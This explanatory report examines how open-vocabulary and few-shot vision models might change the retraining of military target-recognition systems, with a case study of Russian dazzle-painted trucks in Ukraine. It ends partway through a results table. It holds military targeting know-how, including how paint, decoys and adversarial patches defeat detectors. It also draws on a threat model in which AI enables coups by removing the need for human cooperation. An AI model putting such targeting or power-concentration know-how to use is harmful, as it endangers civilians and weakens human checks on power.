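# Open-vocabulary and few-shot vision models and the retraining of military recognition systems

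## What retraining a recognition model involves and what open-vocabulary models change

Armed forces use vision models, programs that learn from example images, to pick out vehicles and people in footage from drones, aircraft and ground cameras. Most of these models are detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it, whereas classifiers only name what an image shows. A conventional detector can report only the categories in its training data, and it often fails when objects in those categories change in appearance. An opponent can cause this failure deliberately with new paint, covers or decoys. The usual remedy is retraining, in which people gather and label new images and use them to adjust the model.

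Two newer families of models might cut that work. An open-vocabulary model looks for the categories a user names in text at the time of use, so a new target may need only a new phrase. A few-shot model learns a new object from a few labelled pictures, typically fewer than about thirty. Most of the work of retraining is not computation, and whether these models remove it, reduce it or shift it onto other people depends on what that work consists of.

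### One update of a fielded model

Suppose a drone unit relies on a detector to find trucks, and the other side starts covering its trucks with cut branches, so the detector misses many of them. Missed trucks don't appear in the output, so the unit discovers the fault only when somebody compares the detector's reports with another source, such as a person watching the same footage. Engineers call the underlying problem distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, lists weather, surroundings and object appearance among the causes, and adds that large general-purpose models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data.

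Someone must then collect images of the trucks in their new state, at different ranges, angles and times of day. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe this as often expensive or infeasible in the military field. War can increase the supply of images. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a platform named Avengers Labs with 5 million labelled battlefield frames, most of them from the country's DELTA combat system. The ministry keeps adding to the collection. It also runs a similar store for drone interceptors, and its article *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* stresses the range of weather, times of day and sensor types in the data. Where real images are scarce, engineers can simulate them. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which adding a large set of simulated military vehicles to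 a small set of real images improved detection, though models trained on simulated images often lose accuracy on real ones.

Next, people label the data by drawing a box around every truck in every frame and attaching a category to it. Training mostly takes computer time, as software adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its boxes and categories come close to the labels. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Engineers still have to decide how much old data to mix in, because a model fine-tuned only on trucks under branches may get worse at recognising trucks without them.

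Testing needs images that played no part in training, because a model can do well on familiar pictures and badly on others. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, used recordings from sites in France and Norway, with a total of 80 videos, 3,316 frames and 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. Only project members can use the set, so no public model has trained on it. Testers also have to recheck what a model did well before further training. When Liezenga and colleagues trained detectors further on civilian drone footage, results improved on aerial views but worsened on ground views.

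Finally, an engineer converts the model into a form that the device's processor can run, installs it on each device and checks it there. Drones carry small processors, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, noted that models are easier to put on drones when they do specific, predictable tasks that need little processing power or memory.

The US Navy has provided one public timing for the whole retraining cycle. Its unmanned underwater vehicles carry models that detect underwater targets, and an update used to take up to six months. In 2022 five software firms received prototype agreements to build a pipeline that tracks, modifies and redeploys these models. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, later reported that an update took just a few days, according to Verdict. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced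 Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* put the reduction at 97 percent, which would shorten six months to about five days.

The figure comes from the office that ran the project, and it measures elapsed time, not how many people worked during those days. It still sets a demanding comparison for open-vocabulary models, because ordinary retraining with good tools can apparently be quick. Quick retraining can also be expensive. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract with Domino Data Lab, one of the five firms, for software that lets minesweeping drones learn new mine types in days instead of months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. The need for retraining also continues after a good update. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, in a statement that the software firm Latent AI published, spoke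 of "constantly changing adversary tactics and adversary capabilities".

### Why it matters who does the work

The people in this chain are drone crews, analysts, labellers, engineers and testers. Some serve in the military and many work for companies. An automated force still needs their cooperation, which gives them some political influence.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this need spreads power through a society. Advanced AI could remove this need, they argue, if leaders could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. They worry most about the military, where machines that fully replace soldiers could obey a very small group. They also point out that AI systems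 could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

Their scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, which is far more capable than a program that finds trucks. Applying the argument to recognition models is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one. If a force's autonomous drones lose much of their ability to recognize vehicles whenever the other side repaints them, the force needs people to fix the models each time, and those people can refuse, stall or tell others about the work. That check would weaken if a single officer could make the same fix by typing a phrase.

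Dependence on specialists was never a strong check on a government, which can pay them well, threaten them or hire a contractor abroad. A few dozen engineers are also easier to screen for loyalty than an army of conscripts. The same dependence burdens forces that nobody suspects of planning a coup, and an army defending its country would be glad to be rid of it. The argument depends on how many people an update needs, how often it needs them, and whether they must keep cooperating or have already provided everything they can.

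### From a fixed list to a comparison with text

A conventional, or closed-set, detector has a fixed list of output categories. For each candidate region of an image, it computes one score per category. Many detectors train on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs with 80 everyday categories. If a detector's list includes "truck" but not "rocket launcher", it labels a launcher as a truck or misses it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) identified this as a basic limit of such systems, because adding any concept requires more labelled data.

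An open-vocabulary model replaces the list with a comparison. An image encoder turns a region of the picture into a vector v, a row of several hundred numbers. A text encoder turns a phrase into a vector t of the same length. The model then computes the cosine similarity of the two:

v·t / (|v||t|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the result, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of several hundred, v = (3, 4) and t = (4, 3) would give 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and doubling v to (6, 8) would give the same result. The model keeps a region when its similarity to at least one phrase exceeds a threshold.

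This works only if the encoders give similar vectors to a picture and to the words that describe it. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI achieved this with CLIP, a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries to cover a wide range of subjects. At each training step, the program computed the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion mismatched pairs.

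After training, the text encoder can turn the names of any set of categories into vectors that serve as a classifier. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. A 2017 attempt to classify ImageNet pictures from text supervision had reached 11.5 percent accuracy.

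Closed-set and open-vocabulary models are similar in structure. Both multiply a region's vector by one stored vector per category. A closed-set model learns these stored vectors from labelled pictures, while an open-vocabulary model produces them from words.

Here is an example with invented similarities and a threshold of 0.28. An image contains a truck in the open, a truck under cut branches, a farm trailer loaded with brushwood, and a shed.

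| Region | "military truck" | "truck covered with branches" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in the open | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Truck under branches | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Trailer with brushwood | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Shed | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With "military truck" as the only phrase, the model reports the truck in the open and misses the hidden one. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 would catch the hidden truck, but the model would also report the shed and the trailer. If the operator adds the phrase "truck covered with branches", the model detects the hidden truck at 0.30, but it also reports the trailer, a false alarm, at 0.32. Any threshold that keeps the hidden truck therefore keeps the trailer too. The operator can try another phrase, but will then have to look at more pictures to find out what false alarms it produces.

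### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Research on these models often reports precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. In the example, the old phrase gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the two phrases together give a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. Adding the new phrase raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, but a commander for whom each false alarm has serious consequences might still prefer the old phrase alone.

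Measured performance can be much worse. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, ran the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 on aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects. It found 21,408 of them and raised 47,058 false alarms, for a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.25. Its F1 score of 0.28 was the highest of the five models tested.

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on the chosen threshold, but average precision (AP) does not. To calculate AP, the evaluator ranks all reports by score, moves down the ranking, notes the precision each time recall increases, and averages these values on a scale from 0 to 100. In the example, the ranking under the old phrase is truck, shed, trailer, truck. Precision is 1 at the first truck and 2/4 at the second, so AP is 75. With both phrases, the ranking becomes truck, trailer, truck, shed, and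 AP rises to 83.

For detectors, the evaluator must also decide when a box counts as correct, usually by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. AP@0.5 counts a box as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. AP@0.5:0.95 averages AP over minimum ratios from 0.5 to 0.95, so more exact boxes score higher. Researchers usually average AP over categories too, and some call the result mAP. AP is convenient for comparing models, but a drone runs at one fixed confidence threshold, and a high AP does not guarantee that anyone has chosen that threshold well.

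### Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and YOLO-World

CLIP matches texts to whole images and draws no boxes. Several groups tried to build detectors that also accept free text. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adds text to a closed-set detector named DINO at three points: when the network refines its image features, when it picks the places worth examining, and when it predicts the final boxes. To pick those places, the network compares all of an image's feature vectors, typically more than 10,000, with the words of the prompt, the text describing what to find. It keeps the 900 that match best as starting points for boxes. On COCO, the largest version reached 52.5 AP without any COCO training data.

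That result made the model well known, but it is zero-shot only in a loose sense. Liu and colleagues call a test zero-shot when the model has not used the training part of the test collection. Elsewhere the term often means that the model has had no training pictures of the category at all. Grounding DINO trained on Objects365, another large collection of labelled everyday objects, many of which also occur in COCO. Liu and colleagues also trained plain DINO, which uses no language, on Objects365 and matched its category names to those of COCO by hand. It scored 46.2, and Grounding DINO of the same size with the same training data scored 46.7. Most of the performance on everyday objects therefore came from labelled boxes of the same kinds of thing. COCO does not test the harder case of a vehicle that nobody has photographed for a public collection.

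OWLv2, which Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby presented in 2023, has a simpler design. It divides the image into patches and matches each patch directly with the text. It was trained on a large amount of data, which Tsourveloudis says came from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion image-text pairs. The training used boxes drawn by software instead of human labels. The version Tsourveloudis tested has 428 million weights and processed 8.5 images a second.

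Models of that size are awkward to run on a drone. For speed, *YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds text matching to YOLO, a family of small, fast detectors. It uses CLIP's text encoder unchanged, computes the cosine similarity described above, and then scales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. On LVIS, a test with 1,203 categories, it reached 35.4 AP at 52 images a second on one data-centre graphics processor.

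YOLO-World also processes the text separately from the images. Earlier open-vocabulary detectors process the text along with each image. In YOLO-World, the operator enters the phrases once, the text encoder turns them into vectors, and the software writes these vectors into the detector's weights. The text encoder can then stay on the ground. Ultralytics, which distributes a version of the software, explains in its documentation, *YOLO-World Model*, that the resulting saved file works like any other YOLO detector and reports only the chosen classes.

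Adding a new word therefore requires exporting the model again and loading the new file on every device, but no training. In flight, the device still runs a detector with a fixed list of classes, although someone wrote that list in words. The update cycle no longer includes collecting training data, labelling it or training the model, but it still includes noticing the failure, testing and loading.

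Testing may even increase, because the effect of a word list is hard to predict. According to the Ultralytics documentation, adding an empty phrase to the list sometimes improves detection, for reasons that are not fully understood. Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO all 80 category names of his aerial test at once and measured an F1 of 0.005. When he prompted only with the categories present in each picture, one at a time, F1 rose to 0.074. An operator can't know in advance which categories a picture contains, but one who cares about three vehicle types can at least keep the list short. Using several synonyms for each object lowered F1 from 0.059 to 0.050.

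YOLO-World is also limited in handling long descriptions because it compresses each phrase into a single vector. It therefore cannot match the separate words of "truck with a white stripe beside a tent" to separate parts of the scene. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) proposes comparing image regions with every word of the phrase while still encoding the text in advance.

### Levels of update and kinds of change

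The simplest way to update an open-vocabulary model is to give it a new phrase. The next simplest is to give it example pictures instead. Because images and text share one vector space, the vector of a photograph can replace the vector of a phrase without further training. *Few-shot target-driven instance detection based on open-vocabulary object detection models* (2024) applies this idea to YOLO-World, and *YOLOE-26* (2026) describes a detector that can work from text, example pictures or a built-in vocabulary.

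To build a linear probe, engineers leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small classifier on top, which takes labelled pictures but little computing. Fine-tuning changes the weights and requires the full cycle of collecting, labelling and testing. Fine-tuning still improves accuracy considerably, even on ordinary photographs. Training further on the COCO image collection raised the largest Grounding DINO's average precision on COCO from 52.5 to 62.6, and a smaller version's from 48.4 to 57.2.

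The most demanding update is to pretrain a new backbone, the large part of the model that turns an image into numbers and that many systems may share. YOLO-World is a small model, yet its pretraining used 32 graphics processors and, across its four sources, a total of about 1.6 million images with 14.8 million annotations. Few military units could do this, but few have to, because OpenAI published the weights of CLIP and the teams behind Grounding DINO and YOLO-World also released theirs. For the argument about coups, this means that a force needs the work of the specialists who built these backbones but not their continuing consent, because they cannot take the files back.

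Which level suffices depends on what the opponent has changed, and four cases behave differently.

When an opponent fields a new type of object, an open-vocabulary model can recognize it from a phrase if the object looks like its description and the training texts contained suitable words. The model probably needs pictures to recognize a vehicle with an unfamiliar designation.

A known type may look different, like the trucks under branches or the Russian trucks in dazzle paint that appeared in Ukraine in 2026. The operator can try describing the new look, but this risks false alarms, as the example showed. The established answer is to train the model on the new look. Ukrinform, in *Thanks to AI, Ukrainian military detect 12,000 targets every week*, reported that the developers of Ukraine's Avengers model keep training it on new data, which helps it recognise tanks hidden in forests, among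 other things. Hofmeijer and colleagues also warn that vision-language models may match words to thermal images poorly because they learned mainly from colour photographs. For a force that works at night, this could rule out the simplest update, a new description.

Decoys, which are built to pass for real targets, pose the opposite problem. A good decoy matches the text description of the target, so the model gives it a high similarity score. A better description of a tank doesn't help, because it fits the dummy tank just as well. More training helps only if the images show a difference between the decoy and the real target.

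The last case is an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a particular model fail. It exploits the model's parameters, and changing the text prompt leaves most of them unchanged. If many systems share a public backbone, an attacker can also study that backbone for as long as they like.

Someone has to work out which of these has happened before choosing a remedy, but they often produce the same symptom: the detector stops reporting trucks. An operator who mistakes a decoy for a new vehicle type and adds a phrase for it makes the system worse.

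### A rough account of the workload

A small formula brings these pieces together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and measure no real force.

W = n(s0c0 + s1c1 + s2c2 + v)

W is the work in specialist-days a year, and n is the number of changes the enemy makes in that year. s0, s1 and s2 are the fractions of those changes that new words, a few pictures and full training can handle, and they add up to 1. c0, c1 and c2 are the specialist-days each of these remedies takes per change. Every change also takes v specialist-days to notice it and test the remedy.

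Suppose changing the words takes 0.1 days, updating from a few pictures takes 2 days, full training takes 10 days, and v, which is added to every change, is 5 days. If all twelve changes in a year need full training, the work takes 12 × (10 + 5) = 180 days. If new words are enough for 40 percent of the changes, a few pictures are enough for another 40 percent, and the rest need full training, the average change takes 0.04 + 0.8 + 2 + 5 = 7.84 days. The year's work then takes about 94 days, a saving of nearly half.

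The opponent may, however, respond to easier updates by making changes more often. If n doubles to 24, the total is about 188 days, slightly more than it was originally. The saving disappears at about 23 changes a year. Whether n rises this much depends on what a change costs the opponent, which can be as little as the price of a few buckets of paint.

The calculation also assumes that the specialists pick the right level on the first try. More realistically, a team tries words, tests them and, if they fail, tries pictures and tests again. If nearly all of v is testing, a change that ends up needing full training requires v three times, and one that needs pictures requires it twice. With the same shares and twelve changes a year, the work then takes about 148 days, and most of the saving disappears.

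If a phrase handled every change at the first attempt, the year's changes would still take about 61 days, almost all of it spent on noticing and testing. Better tools for those two steps could therefore matter more than better models. Cutting v from 5 days to 1 would reduce the mixed case from 94 days to about 46, even if phrases could handle no more of the changes than they do now.

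## Dazzle-painted trucks in Ukraine in 2026

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks covered in black and white stripes began circulating on Telegram. The trucks were KamAZ and Ural models, which haul supplies and troops. A Russian military blogger captioned one picture "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana. The stripes resemble dazzle camouflage, the geometric patterns that the Royal Navy began painting on ships in 1917 so that German submarine crews would misjudge the ships' speed and course.

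By 1 June there were two designs, according to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. One had roughly straight stripes and the other had leaf-like swirls, and both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, suggested in early June that the swirls might have evolved from the stripes. The dates make this doubtful, because the designs surfaced within days of each other, leaving little time for Ukrainian engineers to retrain a model, for the Russians to notice and for somebody to repaint a truck. The pictures could also show two units trying out different ideas.

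The Russians had reason to experiment with truck paint. RFE/RL reported that Ukraine was attacking their supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that military trucks share with civilian vehicles. Such strikes quadrupled between February and May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in The Telegraph. The monitoring group Tochnyi geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a polystyrene body and a reported price of $4,600 to $6,000. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it without further steering.

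Officials have said little. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but gave no specifics. A Brave1 spokesman also told The Economist that Ukraine adapts faster, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, a Ukrainian summary from July. Adapting could mean retraining a model, switching to another camera or warning drone crews.

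### Whether the paint works

The intent is fairly clear, since Russian bloggers have described it. Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026) calls the paint an experiment and says the stripes distort the truck's silhouette so that a drone's optics can't match it to stored target parameters. The effect is much less certain. One of the bloggers France 24 quoted doubted that breaking up the silhouette would do much against modern algorithms, and added that only combat would show whether it did.

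Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication on military technology, doubted that the paint would work, UNITED24 Media reported. Dazzle paint was meant to mislead naval gunners, who estimated distance and movement by eye, and recognition software doesn't rely on those estimates. The historical analogy therefore fails, but the paint could still work for a simpler reason, since a detector may fail on a striped truck if its training images contained none.

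The other reason is that a thermal camera registers the warmth of the engine and body whatever pattern is painted on the truck, so a model that works mainly from thermal images might need no update. Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and ordinary cameras. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told France 24 that the result depends on how the software combines the two kinds of image and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

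A person is also usually in the loop. Defense Express expected that an operator who saw a striped KamAZ would attack it anyway, perhaps without noticing the paint on a thermal screen. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Army TV on 3 June, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*.

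His confidence does not rule out the paint working. Drones and operators have to find a truck before attacking it, and TWZ supposed that the Russians mainly hope to escape detection during the automated search. If software scans the road and alerts the operator only when it recognises something, an unflagged truck may pass without anybody looking at it. The Hornet's choose-and-attack design could let one operator oversee several drones at once, according to RFE/RL. A gap in the software's training protects a truck more when fewer people watch the footage. TWZ also pointed out that the paint makes a truck far more conspicuous to people, so it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera.

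News coverage of the episode does not report how often a fielded model missed painted trucks. The closest evidence is a 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, about the old tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of bombers in 2023. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" identifying a plane. She was speaking about models in general and gave no figures.

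Anyone with the footage could easily measure the paint's effect by running the drone's own model over recordings of painted and unpainted trucks, at similar ranges and in similar light, and comparing the share of each that it finds. Published strike videos can't replace this comparison because they show only the trucks that were found.

### Humphreys's retraining cycle

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint might work, but not for long. He said dazzle paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images used to train the classifier. A person can still easily recognize them. The classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint and restart the cycle. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note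 from his Radionavigation Lab, attributes the problem to "brittleness". Models often depend on very specific features, and the paint covers them with unexpected ones.

The argument is plausible, and its first half follows from how detectors learn. The claim that each round takes as much effort as the last is less certain. The thousands of images needed for retraining must show many different painted trucks. A minute of drone video contains well over a thousand frames, but they show one truck from nearly the same angle, so a model learns little after the first ten. While only a few trucks have the pattern, useful images are scarce, but the pattern also protects only those few trucks. Once it spreads, pictures of it will enter the training data and the advantage will fade, as The Economist argued in the article that UNIAN summarised. Russia would do best with many designs, each on a handful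 of trucks, and hand painting makes that easy.

Using many designs could also backfire. A model trained on stripes, swirls and a few hundred invented patterns might rely less on colour and more on the shape of the cab, wheels and load bed, so the next pattern would confuse it less than the first did. TWZ noted that developers can train models quickly on simulated scenes, but said it was unclear how hard endless dazzle patterns would be to overcome. It cited Moore's concern that programmers could spend inordinate time on this work for little gain.

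A force can copy a retrained model to every new drone before launch, but its opponent has to paint trucks one at a time. If the opponent had 2,000 trucks and painted 40 a day (invented numbers), a new scheme would take 50 days to cover the fleet. A model update that took a week would be ready before a sixth of the trucks had the new paint. Humphreys's cycle is therefore most threatening when retraining is slow. If retraining is fast, Russia would have to keep repainting its trucks to preserve an advantage that lasts a few days.

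### What an open-vocabulary model would skip

An open-vocabulary model could change the cycle in two ways. The better outcome for Ukraine would be that the model still matched a painted truck to the word "truck". Such models learn from very large collections of pictures with text, which include delivery vans covered in advertisements, circus lorries and other vehicles in odd colours. The model might therefore score a striped KamAZ high enough against "truck" to report it. Ukraine would then not need to collect and label images, retrain the model or load new software.

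Someone would still have to confirm that the model was finding the painted trucks, and the force would be searching with a word that fits every lorry on the road. RFE/RL observed that forest green paint and the "Z" symbol Russia uses in its invasion could mark a truck as military. Dazzle paint removes at least the green. A model that does not rely on paint is more robust to repainting, but it loses part of the evidence about whose truck it is.

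If the word "truck" no longer matched the painted trucks, an operator could type a new phrase such as "truck with black and white stripes". Ukraine would not need the thousands of new training images in Humphreys's cycle, but it would still have to notice the new paint scheme, then test and load the new phrase. It may quickly notice a scheme that appears on social media within days, but may take much longer to notice a subtle one.

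Testing still needs pictures, though fewer. Suppose a team has images of 50 different painted trucks, and the new phrase finds 40. The estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

Plus or minus two standard errors gives a range of roughly 69 to 91 percent. With 1,000 trucks, the range would narrow to about 77 to 83 percent. Fifty trucks are enough to tell a useful phrase from a useless one, but not to choose between two fairly good ones. The team would also have to run the phrase on hours of footage of ordinary traffic to count false alarms. That footage is easy to get, but somebody has to check what the model flagged.

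The choice of words also causes problems. A phrase about stripes probably does little to help a detector find trucks painted with swirls. A broader phrase, such as "truck with a bold painted pattern", would cover both designs but also many commercial lorries. In detectors that compress a phrase into a single vector, mentioning stripes might also raise the scores of striped things that are not trucks, such as pedestrian crossings. These are inferences from how the models work. The many false alarms in the aerial test described earlier are a reason for caution.

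So typed phrases would shorten Humphreys's cycle but not end it. They would also let a drone crew make the change without a data team, as long as someone could judge whether it had worked.

### Military buses and school buses

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, agrees with Humphreys that unfamiliar patterns would hurt a detector's performance, but he worries about the remedy. He told RFE/RL that a military recogniser should stay tightly constrained, because engineers who train it on military buses don't want it to classify school buses as military too.

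Machine learning researchers usually want a model to generalise, or handle cases beyond its training images. A recogniser that detects buses in any colour, from any angle and with any markings is a better bus detector. But a military bus and a school bus may have identical bodies and often differ in those details. Each detail that engineers train the model to ignore makes it harder to fool with paint but less able to tell the two buses apart. De Cubber's constraint therefore involves a trade-off, because a recogniser that requires familiar military features will wrongly flag fewer school buses but miss more repainted trucks.

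The balance between correct detections and false alarms depends heavily on how much of the traffic is military. The following table uses invented rates for a road with 1,000 vehicles a day. The narrow model detects 60 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian ones. The wide model detects 90 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent.

| Military vehicles on the road | Model | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Share of flags that are military |
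|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Narrow | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| 100 | Wide | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | Narrow | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 20 | Wide | 18 | 98 | 16% |

On the busier military road, the wide model finds 30 more trucks but also flags 81 more civilian vehicles. On the road with only 20 military vehicles, it finds six more and flags 88 more civilian ones. The same software therefore becomes more dangerous as drones fly further from the front, if military traffic thins out there and civilian traffic doesn't.

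An operator who checks every alert carefully can catch these errors. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, though some experts have suggested that the Hornet can identify and hit targets alone. Checking every alert also takes up the time that automation is supposed to save. When most alerts turn out to be civilian cars, one person watching several drones has to spend a lot of time rejecting them and may start to do it badly.

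Some fielded software already leaves the operator to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the paint by at least a year, describes an add-on kit by the Ukrainian company ZIR. Its software recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars, minivans and trucks. Armies use civilian vehicles, so recognising them has a military purpose, but it also means that a target the software recognises can be a family car.

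TWZ suggested that a drone could be retrained to hunt the dazzle pattern itself, since nothing else on the battlefield would look like it and any vehicle painted with it would be hostile by default. As long as that is true, the paint helps civilians, because it distinguishes army trucks from other traffic better than green paint did. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, doubted that a model would flag only the painted trucks. She told France 24 that if engineers train too aggressively on the pattern, the system may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The risk is at least as great when a model works from a typed phrase, which describes the pattern far more loosely than a set of photographs does. TWZ's reasoning about the battlefield may also not hold on supply roads that civilians use.

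Models make such errors even when vehicles have not been repainted. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a review by the Institute for the Study of War, describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### How Ukraine and the United States keep models current

Before the dazzle paint appeared, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrained their recognition models on new operational data to keep up with decoys and camouflage, CSIS found in interviews with officials and manufacturers. They favoured small models trained on small sets of images, because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

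Avengers, the defence ministry's team for analysing drone footage, had already dealt with a larger change than new paint on vehicles. Early in the 2022 invasion, its models worked on video from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped moving freely past those cameras, and both the footage and the models became much less useful. A new text prompt could not have solved this, because the vehicles were no longer in view of the cameras. The team had to start over with drone video, in which vehicles appear at other angles and sizes. The ministry didn't have enough staff to label all the new footage, so volunteers and private companies helped, following written rules on matters such as resolution and season.

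The team also keeps separate images for testing. For a given Russian tank, these show it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. Open-vocabulary models still need testing, and a collection like this helps with that. If it also included a few dozen painted trucks, an engineer could try ten phrases in an afternoon. But the ministry needed labellers and engineers to build the collection, and the phrases were supposed to make their work unnecessary.

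CSIS reported one concrete update time in Ukraine, for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles. Zvook needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new weapon to train its software, and the team then updates all the stations remotely. Training software to recognize a truck is probably harder, since a truck's appearance varies with angle, light and background. The week also covers only collecting data. Still, a cycle of one or two weeks looks achievable, and a paint scheme would then stay effective for closer to weeks than months.

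Avengers lets vetted outside developers train models on selected footage inside a protected environment, without taking the data away. A drone maker can ask for video that matches its own cameras and flight altitude. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of combat footage to train models for drones. The crews who filmed it can't take it back, just as the makers of public backbones can't withdraw their models. But footage from before late May 2026 would show few striped trucks, if any, so a force that wants to keep its models up to date with new paint patterns needs a continuing supply from people at the front.

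Automation has made skilled drone pilots easier to replace and the people who maintain the models more important. According to CSIS, learning to operate a drone with automated features takes between 30 minutes and a day, while flying by hand required extensive practice. But ISW noted in 2025 that operators or developers still had to modify and train models for new environments, and that Ukraine was reportedly short of people with AI experience. If a typed phrase were enough to make a model recognize new targets reliably, these people would become easier to replace too.

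The US Army is trying to involve soldiers in adapting its recognition software. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, announced in October 2026 that it had tried its aided target recognition (AiTR) software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it to new missions. The Army trains the software's models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged objects in poor conditions. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the centre, said the work with soldiers showed "what works for rapid AiTR adaptation".

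The announcement gave no timeframe for "rapid", whereas the Defense Innovation Unit has claimed updates within days for the Navy's underwater drones. It also included no detection rates, and a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona had yet to take place. The documented method in both countries is to train on images, with soldiers reporting where the software fails. An army that replaced this training with typed phrases would need those reports just as much, and more often if crews could change the phrases themselves.

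## Naming 18 military vehicles with CLIP

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that does defence research, tried the two kinds of update that take the least work, new words and a few labelled pictures, on the same set of military vehicles. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) argue in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* that a model like CLIP can classify new vehicle types from written descriptions alone, which would help a force whose opponent keeps fielding new variants.

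The test used about 50 public photographs of each of 18 established vehicle types. Five of the types are tanks, including the similar-looking Soviet and Russian T-62, T-72 and T-90. The others include troop carriers, reconnaissance vehicles, self-propelled guns and a military truck. For each type, 16 randomly chosen pictures were used for training, 4 for validation and the rest for testing.

The task was classification, so every picture showed one of the 18 vehicles and the model only had to pick its name. Random guessing would be right about 5.6 percent of the time. Detection from a drone is harder, because the system must also find the vehicle and ignore everything that isn't one.

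### Accuracy from names alone

The team compared nine pretrained models without giving them any of the training pictures. Three were OpenAI's original CLIP models, three were CLIPA models, and three were Perception Encoders, which Meta released in 2025. CLIPA's developers reduced the computing needed for training by starting with small images and enlarging them later.

| Model | Family | Zero-shot accuracy |
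|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Original CLIP | 31.0% |
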